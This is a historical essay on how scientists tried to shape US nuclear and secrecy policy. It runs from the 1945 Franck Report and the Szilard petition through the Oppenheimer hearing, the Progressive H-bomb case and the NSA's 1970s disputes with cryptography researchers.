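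*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. The basic physics was common knowledge, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had uranium. A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either, since an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. The report estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report.

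They then argued against a surprise attack whether or not nations could agree to control nuclear weapons. If nations could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust they needed to do so, so America should first show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If they could not agree, an arms race would begin the morning after the first demonstration, so America should delay even a demonstration until it had a substantial stockpile, which the physicists expected to take five or six years.

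The second half of this argument was weaker because it depended on rivals holding back for lack of proof that a bomb would work, but Stalin had spies in the project and a bomb programme of his own. Franck's group knew about neither, though it conceded that leaks might start the race anyway.

Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with a note suggesting that Stimson need not give it much attention yet, since the scientific panel would consider it within days. He also complained that the scientists had left out the lives that military use might save, though they had discussed this. Army censors later inked over parts of every copy. They also reworded a passage saying that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", because they saw it as a slight.

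The panel answered on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel members acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed, but they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". It had therefore endorsed an attack without knowing whether Japan could be made to surrender another way, and its endorsement gave officials an answer from scientists to the Franck Report.

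The panel also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Truman and Stimson had agreed on 6 June to stall if the Soviets asked. On 21 June the Interim Committee advised Truman to mention a new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference, and the panel may have helped to change the committee's mind. Truman did mention it, but only in passing, which was far less than Bohr had wanted.

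### A poll and a petition

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to poll the scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
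| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration but make no military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Seventy-two per cent of voters wanted some demonstration and a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use of the bomb. But nobody had defined a "military demonstration in Japan". Some voters may have imagined an attack on an isolated base, while an official could read the phrase as permission to bomb one city and then wait. Compton told the Army that he also preferred the most popular option, so the poll put little pressure on anyone to change the plan.

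Szilard chose a petition, and his first version, dated 3 July, took a harder line than the final one. In a covering letter to colleagues at other sites, he wrote that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, the petition spread quickly until the Army stopped it on the grounds that it implied a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

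Seventy people at the Met Lab, including Szilard, signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The Army issued the bombing order on 25 July, and Groves held the petition until August before sending it to Stimson's office. An assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

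After the war Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the Espionage Act and found none. Less famous signers of the petition had less protection. According to the Nuclear Museum, few continued in weapons work, because many could not get a clearance and others no longer wanted one. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the archives, found two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He concluded that officials had used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists do not show who lost a job because of them.

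### The hydrogen bomb

By 1949, scientists had a formal advisory role. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency created by the 1946 law that scientists had lobbied over, had taken charge of nuclear weapons work in 1947. Its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, gave it technical advice. After the Soviet test of August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Such a bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its power had no obvious upper limit because designers could keep adding fuel.

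The eight members present at the meeting in late October opposed a crash programme, although they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected that nobody could confine such a bomb to military targets, and that making tritium, the heavy hydrogen it was expected to need, would take reactor capacity away from making plutonium for atomic bombs. They also asked the government to declassify enough about the weapon to allow a public statement of policy.

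The eight split over how firmly to reject the Super. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others signed the majority statement, which said the country should never build it because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also argued that an American project would not deter the Soviets, and that the United States could set an example that limited war by holding back.

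Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority statement, which called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". But they proposed that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. Even without inspectors, they argued, other countries would probably detect a test, and the United States could still retaliate with atomic bombs. This difference from the majority mattered because a Soviet refusal would have left the president free to go ahead.

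The five commissioners voted three to two against the crash programme. Lewis Strauss, one of the two in favour, lobbied Truman directly. Teller and Lawrence lobbied members of Congress, and the military chiefs argued for development. Truman appointed a committee made up of the secretaries of state and defence and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who had opposed the programme. On 31 January 1950 the committee met him for about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that America had no choice. That day he announced that work on the weapon would continue.

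Historians still disagree about whether restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. His account counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example. The weapons scientist Herbert York argued that waiting would have been fairly safe, because the United States could have responded to a Soviet test before the balance of power shifted. His argument fits the minority's plan better, since it did not depend on Soviet goodwill.

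### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, had its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, draw up charges. Nichols had forwarded Szilard's petition in 1945.

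Nichols's letter contained twenty-four allegations. Twenty-three concerned Oppenheimer's ties to communists and his conduct during the war. A serious one involved his friend Haakon Chevalier, who had told him about a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer rejected the approach but delayed reporting it, and then told security officers a false story. The commission had known most of what was in these twenty-three allegations when it cleared him in 1947. The remaining allegation, which was new, was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision and discouraged other scientists from working on it.

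A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer when he had acquired moral doubts about the hydrogen bomb and why he had not had them about the atomic bomb. Robb treated a change of mind on policy as a possible sign of unreliability. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in "hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Rabi pointed out that Oppenheimer was only a consultant, so "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period". Bush told the board that no such body should judge whether a man could serve his country just because he had expressed strong opinions.

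The proceeding was officially an inquiry, but Oppenheimer had fewer protections than a defendant in court. The board spent a week before the hearing reading his FBI file with Robb and refused to let his lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. Garrison had no clearance, so he could not read the secret documents Robb used and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed them. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his talks with his lawyers to Strauss.

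The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and thought more enthusiasm from him would have encouraged other scientists to work on it. By this standard, an adviser could be denied clearance for not promoting a policy he had honestly advised against.

Nichols then sent the commissioners a new recommendation that put more weight on Oppenheimer's truthfulness, and the defence never saw it. On 29 June, a day before his contract expired, the commission voted four to one against him. The main opinion cited defects of character and his associations, and denied that his views on the hydrogen bomb had counted. Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the wartime project, dissented. The Los Alamos National Laboratory now lists his opposition to the hydrogen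 bomb among the commission's real grounds. The false story of 1943 would have troubled any security board, but he had already been cleared despite it, and his policy advice was the main thing that had changed since then.

Jennifer Granholm, the secretary of energy, vacated the decision in December 2022. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cites a flawed process, which broke the commission's own rules, and later evidence of bias. In her order, Granholm also noted that the commission seemed more interested in discrediting Oppenheimer than in protecting secrets. The correction restored his reputation, but he had died in 1967 and could not regain his influence.

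### Do advisers need power?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis studied these failures for Bismarck Analysis, a consultancy. Langosco (2022) reports in *Linkpost* that they concluded prestige, access, expertise and good arguments were not enough, and that only people with the power to decide can count on influencing the outcome. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts the weaker claim that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they work in.

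The choice of targets supports the strong version. Officers and scientists had put Kyoto on the list, and Secretary of War Stimson removed it because of its place in Japanese culture. His veto did more to protect a Japanese city than the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, which seventy scientists signed.

But people with formal authority lost too. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, urged in late June 1945 that Japan receive a warning, to no effect. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners opposed the crash programme in 1949, and Truman overruled them. Burja and Lerangis could answer that the president was the real decision-maker in each case. But that would make their thesis close to a truism, that the decision-maker decides, and it would not help anyone who cannot become president.

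Another explanation, from Ramiro, a commenter on Langosco's post, is that officials saw Bohr and Szilard as experts on building the bomb but not on using it, and that the two scientists' conclusions clashed with what officials wanted. Scientists without power had succeeded when their conclusions matched what officials wanted. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees when they revived the British bomb project in 1940, but they were telling a government at war how to get a weapon.

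The test ban shows that such advice can also lead to restraint. By 1957 Eisenhower wanted to limit nuclear testing, but Strauss and Teller told him that a ban would hurt American weapons development and that the Soviets could cheat. That October Rabi, who knew Eisenhower from Columbia University, disputed this in front of Strauss. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower appointed a full-time science adviser, James Killian, and brought a committee of scientists into the White House. In April 1958 they advised him that a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in weapon design.

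Scientists from East and West met in Geneva that summer and judged that about 170 monitoring stations could detect explosions as small as roughly five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's power. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered negotiations and a one-year pause in testing. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviets resumed testing in 1961.

Eisenhower wanted a test ban without the advisers' prompting, and public alarm about fallout also pushed him towards one. The advisers gave him an answer to the technical objection that his own officials had used to block it. But new data soon showed that small underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, and the two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect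 the other's explosions from outside, much as Fermi and Rabi had proposed in 1949.

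## The atomic secrecy law and its test in court, 1945–1979

The scientists' reports and petitions had failed to change how the government used the bomb. They got another chance to influence policy in the autumn of 1945, when Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime. They helped defeat one bill and pass another, which put a civilian commission in charge. The same law created Restricted Data, the "born secret" category of nuclear information. The government first asked a court to enforce this secrecy against a publisher in 1979, and the case ended before any higher court could rule.

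### The May-Johnson bill

For two months after Hiroshima the scientists said little in public, because the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". Meanwhile they formed associations at the main laboratories. On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted and which was named after its House and Senate sponsors.

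The bill proposed a nine-member commission with power over all atomic research and production, and a full-time administrator and deputy under it. Civilians were meant to fill those posts, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* mentions provisions that seemed to allow the military indirect influence.

General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant defended the bill in the House. Lawrence, Fermi and (with some misgivings) Oppenheimer found it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. But many scientists at the Met Lab in Chicago and at Oak Ridge thought it would prolong the Army's control of research, which they had tolerated only because of the war. They especially disliked the penalties of up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules.

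The House Military Affairs Committee held its hearings on only two days, 9 and 18 October (*Atomic energy*, 1945). By the end of the month, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington and founded a national federation, which became the Federation of American Scientists. Drueding's thesis on the movement, *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), describes most members as young working scientists. Of twenty-three delegates at the Washington office that November, only six were thirty-five or older. Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Fermi and other laboratory leaders who already advised the government stayed out.

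Members testified before committees, lectured to citizens' groups, spoke on the radio and kept the subject on newspaper editorial pages. Harold Urey and Herbert Anderson, two of the scientists Time magazine named in its account of the protests, had helped keep fission results secret in 1940, so they did not oppose all secrecy.

This campaign succeeded where Szilard's petition had failed in July, partly because the bomb was no longer secret and the Army could not keep the scientists' objections inside its channels. The scientists were also lucky that senators were quarrelling over which committee should handle the bill and that Truman withdrew his support for it late in the year.

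### How the McMahon bill changed

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut became chairman of a new special committee on atomic energy and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December. His first draft gave the government a monopoly over fissionable material but left scientists free to share basic science, which it defined as theoretical knowledge plus "all results capable of accomplishment". The commission could restrict only the processes and techniques for achieving those results, and only within the meaning of the Espionage Act. A physicist could therefore have reported that a reaction worked, but not necessarily how to run it in a plant. Groves objected to the weak security provisions and the small role for the military.

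The committee spent almost four months on the bill. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the changes in a study printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). From the start, the senators worried more about security than the scientists did. In January and February 1946 they learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and Canadian authorities announced the arrest of twenty-two people. None was American, but the news strengthened the case for tighter control. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, also warned that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on militarily useful information they had discovered themselves.

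In April the committee replaced the distinction between science and technique with the category of Restricted Data. It renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information", and made every other aim of the bill subject to "the common defense and security". In the House, conservatives called the bill a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and a motion to send it back to committee failed by nine votes. The House added the death penalty for the worst disclosures, which the Senate accepted. The House also wanted a military representative on the commission, but gave way in negotiations with the Senate, as Time reported. Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August.

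| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nine commissioners, with an administrator and deputy | Full-time commissioners and little military presence | Five civilian commissioners, who must consult a military committee |
| Publication | Commission has sweeping power over research | Basic science free, techniques restricted | All data on weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power secret until released |
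| Penalties | Up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine | Those of the Espionage Act | Up to death for disclosure meant to injure the United States |

The scientists had therefore won on who would run atomic energy and lost much of what they wanted on publication.

### How an idea can be born secret

McMahon's first draft distinguished between science and technique, but the Act defines secret information only by its subject. Information on a covered subject is secret without any official having to decide that it is. This suited the Manhattan Project's papers, which were all secret already, but the definition does not mention who produced the information.

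In a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, law professor Mary Cheh showed that the atomic secrecy law could cover a calculation in a private notebook. A 1954 revision had added the "design" of weapons to the information the law covered. Design includes research data, and research includes theoretical analysis.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Congress meant the law to cover private work. The phrase "all data" has no exception, and two people who had worked on the bill in 1946 wrote in a 1948 book that it covered an individual scientist's private research. Cheh answered that the debates in Congress never discussed private work, and that the rules on who may have "access" to Restricted Data make sense only if the government holds it. In 1947 the attorney general thought Congress had probably meant to include private work, but he suggested an amendment to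 remove the doubt, and Congress did not act on the suggestion. The broad reading fits the wording and Patterson's warning, but such a drastic limit on private speech needed an open decision from Congress, which it never made.

### The Pennsylvania textbook

Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania ran into the problem before the law was finished. They had worked on radar during the war and had no duty to keep the bomb's secrets. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and his colleagues gave seminars on how the bomb worked (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). They drew on physics published before the war and Henry Smyth's official history, which the government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki.

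Smyth had mentioned only the obvious way to set off a bomb, shooting one piece of fissile material into another. The Pennsylvania group's manuscript, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*, added that compressing the material by implosion could also work. The group did not know that the Nagasaki bomb had worked this way, or that officials treated even the word "implosion" as taboo.

Their publisher consulted two critics, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of the book secret. The authors denounced censorship at a press conference, but then sent the department the manuscript and asked it to confirm that they were free to publish. Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, saw that officials could not ask for specific cuts without telling the authors which of their guesses were right. He urged the department to say only that the book involved no project work.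 Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed.

William Hutchinson, who ran the project's declassification office, argued that the authors must have seen secret reports to know the rate of plutonium production or the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the rate came from Niels Bohr, quoted in the *New York Times*, and that the word was in the dictionary. The authors agreed to drop the section if Groves would write that they were not under suspicion, but he declined.

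The new Act made their position worse, because the thirty or forty copies of the original they had sent out might now contain Restricted Data. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list the recipients from memory. William Parsons, a naval officer who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, feared that the atomic energy commissioners could themselves be liable if they allowed publication. The book finally appeared in late 1948 without the section, and apparently nobody reviewed it. That year Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student, faced a security clearance hearing in which officials held it against him. Implosion stayed classified until 1951, well after the Soviet Union had mastered it.

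The authors probably could have published the book in early 1946 without asking anyone. Once they asked, officials had to approve it or object to it.

### Requests, permits and contracts

For decades the Atomic Energy Commission usually got its way without going to court. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a physicist who advised the commission. The editors believed the technical content was already widely published, but they complied. The commission then supervised the destruction of the original copies and printing plates.

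The 1954 revision let companies into nuclear power if they followed the commission's security rules. In 1960 several wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might let a country produce bomb material in small, hidden plants. The commission felt it could not refuse, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research. It extended its permit rules to companies that wanted none of its data. Four firms worked under permits and later under contracts that paid them nothing. In 1967 the government decided that private centrifuge work should stop, which was catastrophic for the one firm that had no other business.

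The commission's staff also spent five years on a regulation for "Private Restricted Data". Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Justice Department, doubted that Congress had granted such a drastic power, because he would have expected the law to state it explicitly. The New York City Bar Association called the proposal unconstitutional. The commission shelved it in 1969 and returned to contracts, which companies had agreed to sign. Cheh found that almost every firm complied voluntarily, so the government had little need to test its authority in court.

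### *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland studied public documents, interviewed officials and worked out what they left unsaid. The government never argued that he had used classified documents. His second article, "The H-Bomb Secret", described the Teller–Ulam design, the arrangement used in large hydrogen bombs, in about eighteen manuscript pages with seven sketches. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy did not protect the country and that citizens needed the facts to judge nuclear policy.

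Like the Pennsylvania group, the magazine asked the government to check its work. The Department of Energy received the article on 27 February 1979, with a request to verify its technical accuracy. Officials replied that about a fifth of the text and all the sketches were Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

Judge Robert Warren stopped publication the next day and granted a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial, on 26 March. American courts apply a strong presumption against prior restraint, but in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had said that the government could still block publication of some information, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren found that the hydrogen bomb's design was a comparable secret.

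Judge Warren first had to decide whether the design was secret. Bethe, whose article the commission had censored in 1950, now supported the government and swore that the design was not in the public literature. Warren agreed that some of the concepts were new to the public. He added that Morland had needed skill to select and combine the relevant facts, so the article could do harm even where those facts were already known.

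Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, since that takes a large industry and many able scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by sparing it "blind alleys". He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish in 1971. He said those papers were about past events, and no specific statute had forbidden their release.

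Warren's deciding argument was the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct the mistake if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, and nobody can enjoy free speech "unless one first enjoys the freedom to live". He compared the worst possible result of publication with the ordinary result of censorship, and left out how likely each one was. By that standard, the government could stop any article with some remote connection to nuclear war. His point about compilation is stronger, because a clear synthesis can save a weapons programme work even if each fact in it is public.

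The Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the 1945 campaign, warned the magazine that the article could damage both the First Amendment and efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. It favoured an out-of-court settlement. Warren offered five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, but the two sides did not reach an agreement and he issued the injunction.

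### How the case collapsed

The government's claim that the design was secret soon weakened. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report containing hydrogen bomb information in the public library at Los Alamos, where it had been available for more than four years. Officials said they had declassified the report by mistake. Four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the Department of Energy was misusing classification, and the department classified their letter.

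Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, also wrote an eighteen-page letter arguing that anyone could deduce Morland's concepts from what government scientists had already published. The department classified this letter too, and the government got a temporary order against a Berkeley student newspaper that planned to print it. But on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter in full.

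The government then dropped both cases, because no court order could make the information secret again. Doing so may also have avoided a defeat. The judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had already heard the *Progressive* case and, according to Wellerstein, were sceptical that information from readily available sources could be secret. The court dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue.

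No appeal court therefore decided whether Restricted Data covers private ideas, or whether the Constitution allows an injunction to protect it. In a settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone and released about 95 per cent of the secret court papers. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, and the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000.

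The department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the law had worked, because two courts had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the information had come out anyway and that the government had convicted nobody. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether the threat of using the law was the real weapon, and Fygi said that "may very well be true". The threat was greatest for scientists in government laboratories, because prosecutors did not have to show that an employee who disclosed Restricted Data had reason to expect harm to the country.

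### What the scientists gained and lost

Nuclear weapons work stayed under civilian control. The commission ran it until the mid-1970s, when other civilian agencies took over the commission's duties, and the Department of Energy runs it now. But civilian officials could be as strict as the Army. The commission censored *Scientific American*, and in 1954 it revoked Oppenheimer's clearance.

Open discussion narrowed. In 1948 the commission released most research in mathematics, instruments, and the physical and biological sciences, but kept work on uranium, plutonium and reactors secret. The next year Fermi told Congress that he avoided atomic energy in his nuclear physics course at Chicago because a student might ask a question he was not allowed to answer. He knew fairly well what was secret, but he was uncertain enough to avoid the subject. The scientists' movement had largely shut down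 by 1950. Drueding attributes this to money troubles and to the suspicion of communism, over which politically active scientists had begun to lose their clearances. Making whole subjects secret also appealed to other officials, including those at the NSA who wanted a similar law for encryption.

People disagree about whether the law slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1980 the Department of Energy called born secrecy vital to preventing that spread. Warren inferred that the information was hard to get because only five countries had a hydrogen bomb twenty-six years after the first American one. But he had also found that building such a bomb requires a large industry, which could explain the small number just as well.

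Secrecy could also alert other countries to the research it was meant to hide. In 1940 American physicists arranged to withhold nuclear research from publication to hold back Germany. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Fermi, Szilard and others had stopped appearing in the journals, and concluded that the Americans had made their nuclear research secret. He wrote to Stalin to urge work on a uranium bomb.

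Secrecy probably protected engineering details better than basic ideas, which other physicists could work out for themselves, and it did more to delay other countries than to provide lasting safety. The senators who created Restricted Data expected no more than that. In their report on the 1946 bill, they described atomic secrets as things other nations "can and will discover" and warned that the protection was growing weaker "day by day".

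## Cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975–1982

The National Security Agency never got a law that made encryption secret the way the Atomic Energy Act made nuclear information secret. When university researchers began publishing strong ciphers in the 1970s, its officials had to rely on export rules, patent law, research grants and persuasion. The researchers kept their freedom to publish, and most of their representatives accepted a voluntary system for showing researchers' papers to the agency. The researchers had less success with the encryption standard that American banks and government offices would use, because the agency helped shorten the standard's key.

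### Public keys

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which in a computer is a string of digits. Until the 1970s the sender and the receiver needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it safely beforehand. Governments could afford couriers, but two strangers on a computer network could not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution called public-key cryptography. Each person publishes one of a pair of related keys and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Such systems depend on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody had found a quick way to recover the primes from the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts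 Institute of Technology (MIT) used this problem to build a practical system known as RSA. After *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

*A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of secret lectures for new NSA staff, described the agency's "near-monopoly" in cryptography in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. The agency already knew of the Stanford idea, because three mathematicians at its British counterpart, GCHQ, had secretly developed public-key methods a few years earlier. *Non-Secret Encryption* (Bomgardner), an article from the NSA's history centre, quotes an agency official's report in October 1976 that "Non-Secret Encryption", the British name for the technique, was "a 'SECRET' no longer". The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material,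 so it could not accuse them of leaking anything.

### Meyer's letter and Stanford's lawyer

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking laws on arms exports, atomic secrets and classified information. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would present more work. Meyer gave only his home address, but two reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. He had written on his own initiative, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), but Hellman had no way of knowing that in 1977.

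Hellman took the letter to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). In a memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that leaving them with weak ciphers also threatened national security. He added that he had earlier tried to avoid "stepping on [the] toes" of the NSA, but that its staff would not tell him which subjects to leave alone.

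Schwartz concluded that the group could legally publish. Neither the president's order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on ciphers. The Arms Export Control Act was a greater danger because a prosecutor might call a public talk an export. Such a case might not survive a First Amendment challenge, however. Hellman recalled Schwartz saying that Stanford would defend him in court, but "we can't go to jail for you".

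The symposium began three days later, on 10 October. Graduate students usually present their own work, but Schwartz advised against it. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long trial would harm a student more than a tenured professor. The two students wanted to speak anyway at first, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

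The Pennsylvania scientists who wrote the atomic bomb textbook had asked the War Department for permission before publishing, and had to drop a section. Hellman asked his university's lawyer instead, so officials had to either prosecute him or let him speak. This worked because a wealthy university was willing to pay for a test case and a tenured professor was willing to be the defendant. A researcher without tenure or a university's financial backing might reasonably have decided not to speak.

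The law remained unclear. In May 1978 the Justice Department sent the president's science adviser an opinion on whether the arms export rules could constitutionally restrict privately developed cryptography. The department found almost no court decisions to rely on, and kept the opinion private until a House subcommittee released it in 1980. In February 1980 the State Department issued a statement meant to reassure scholars about the rules. Courts did not rule on encryption software until the 1990s.

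### Secrecy orders in Milwaukee and Seattle

The agency had stronger legal authority over patents. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university's Milwaukee campus. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. Under the order, he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he disclosed the invention's principles to anyone but federal agents.

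Davida could hardly comply with the order. He told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of it by telephone, while several students waiting in his office listened. He had put some of the material in a grant proposal, and the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. He had to name the people he had sent it to, which could make them subject to the order too, and he worried about having to prove that he had not leaked the material.

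At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against three Seattle inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai publicly accused the agency of planning to limit Americans' privacy. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the head of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had paid for Davida's research, and newspapers covered the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle order on 11 October. The Seattle inventors received their patent in February 1980.

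Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become NSA director the month of Meyer's letter, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error. The material was already in print, and a middle manager had made the decision without higher review. Inman set up a committee to check future requests. His reviewers disagreed about the scrambler, and he chose secrecy himself because he thought doubtful cases should "err on the side of national security". He later complained that the dispute had helped sales, since buyers would assume a device the NSA wanted to suppress worked well.

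Inman also argued that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent for profit. Davida replied that the university would receive most of the profit and could spend it on research. Inman's argument shows how little the order could achieve, since it stopped an inventor who applied for a patent but not one who published the same idea directly in a journal.

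Publicity got both secrecy orders lifted, but neither case changed the law. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Three appeals had reached the secretary of commerce since 1958, and each time officials had withdrawn the order before the secretary decided. Davida and Nicolai were unusual in having a story they could tell reporters without describing their inventions. An inventor without a chancellor or a publicist to help would have found it harder to get the same attention.

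### Who pays for research

The dispute over grants had started earlier, in June 1975, when a researcher who worked with the NSA told the NSF that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law, and the NSA's legal office knew of none. In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, who later gave the secret lectures, visited Fred Weingarten, the NSF official responsible for such grants. By Weingarten's account, they suggested that a presidential directive gave them "control" of all cryptographic work. When he said he had already checked, they dropped the point but remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

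Weingarten agreed to send the NSA proposals for technical comment but refused to accept secret advice like "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Corry then wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to help consider the "security implications" of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, wrote in a memo that he had made no such agreement.

The Senate committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the foundation to refuse grants. The agency had reviewed the proposal for the most important grant, which funded Rivest's work on RSA, and raised no objection. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, this was because the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

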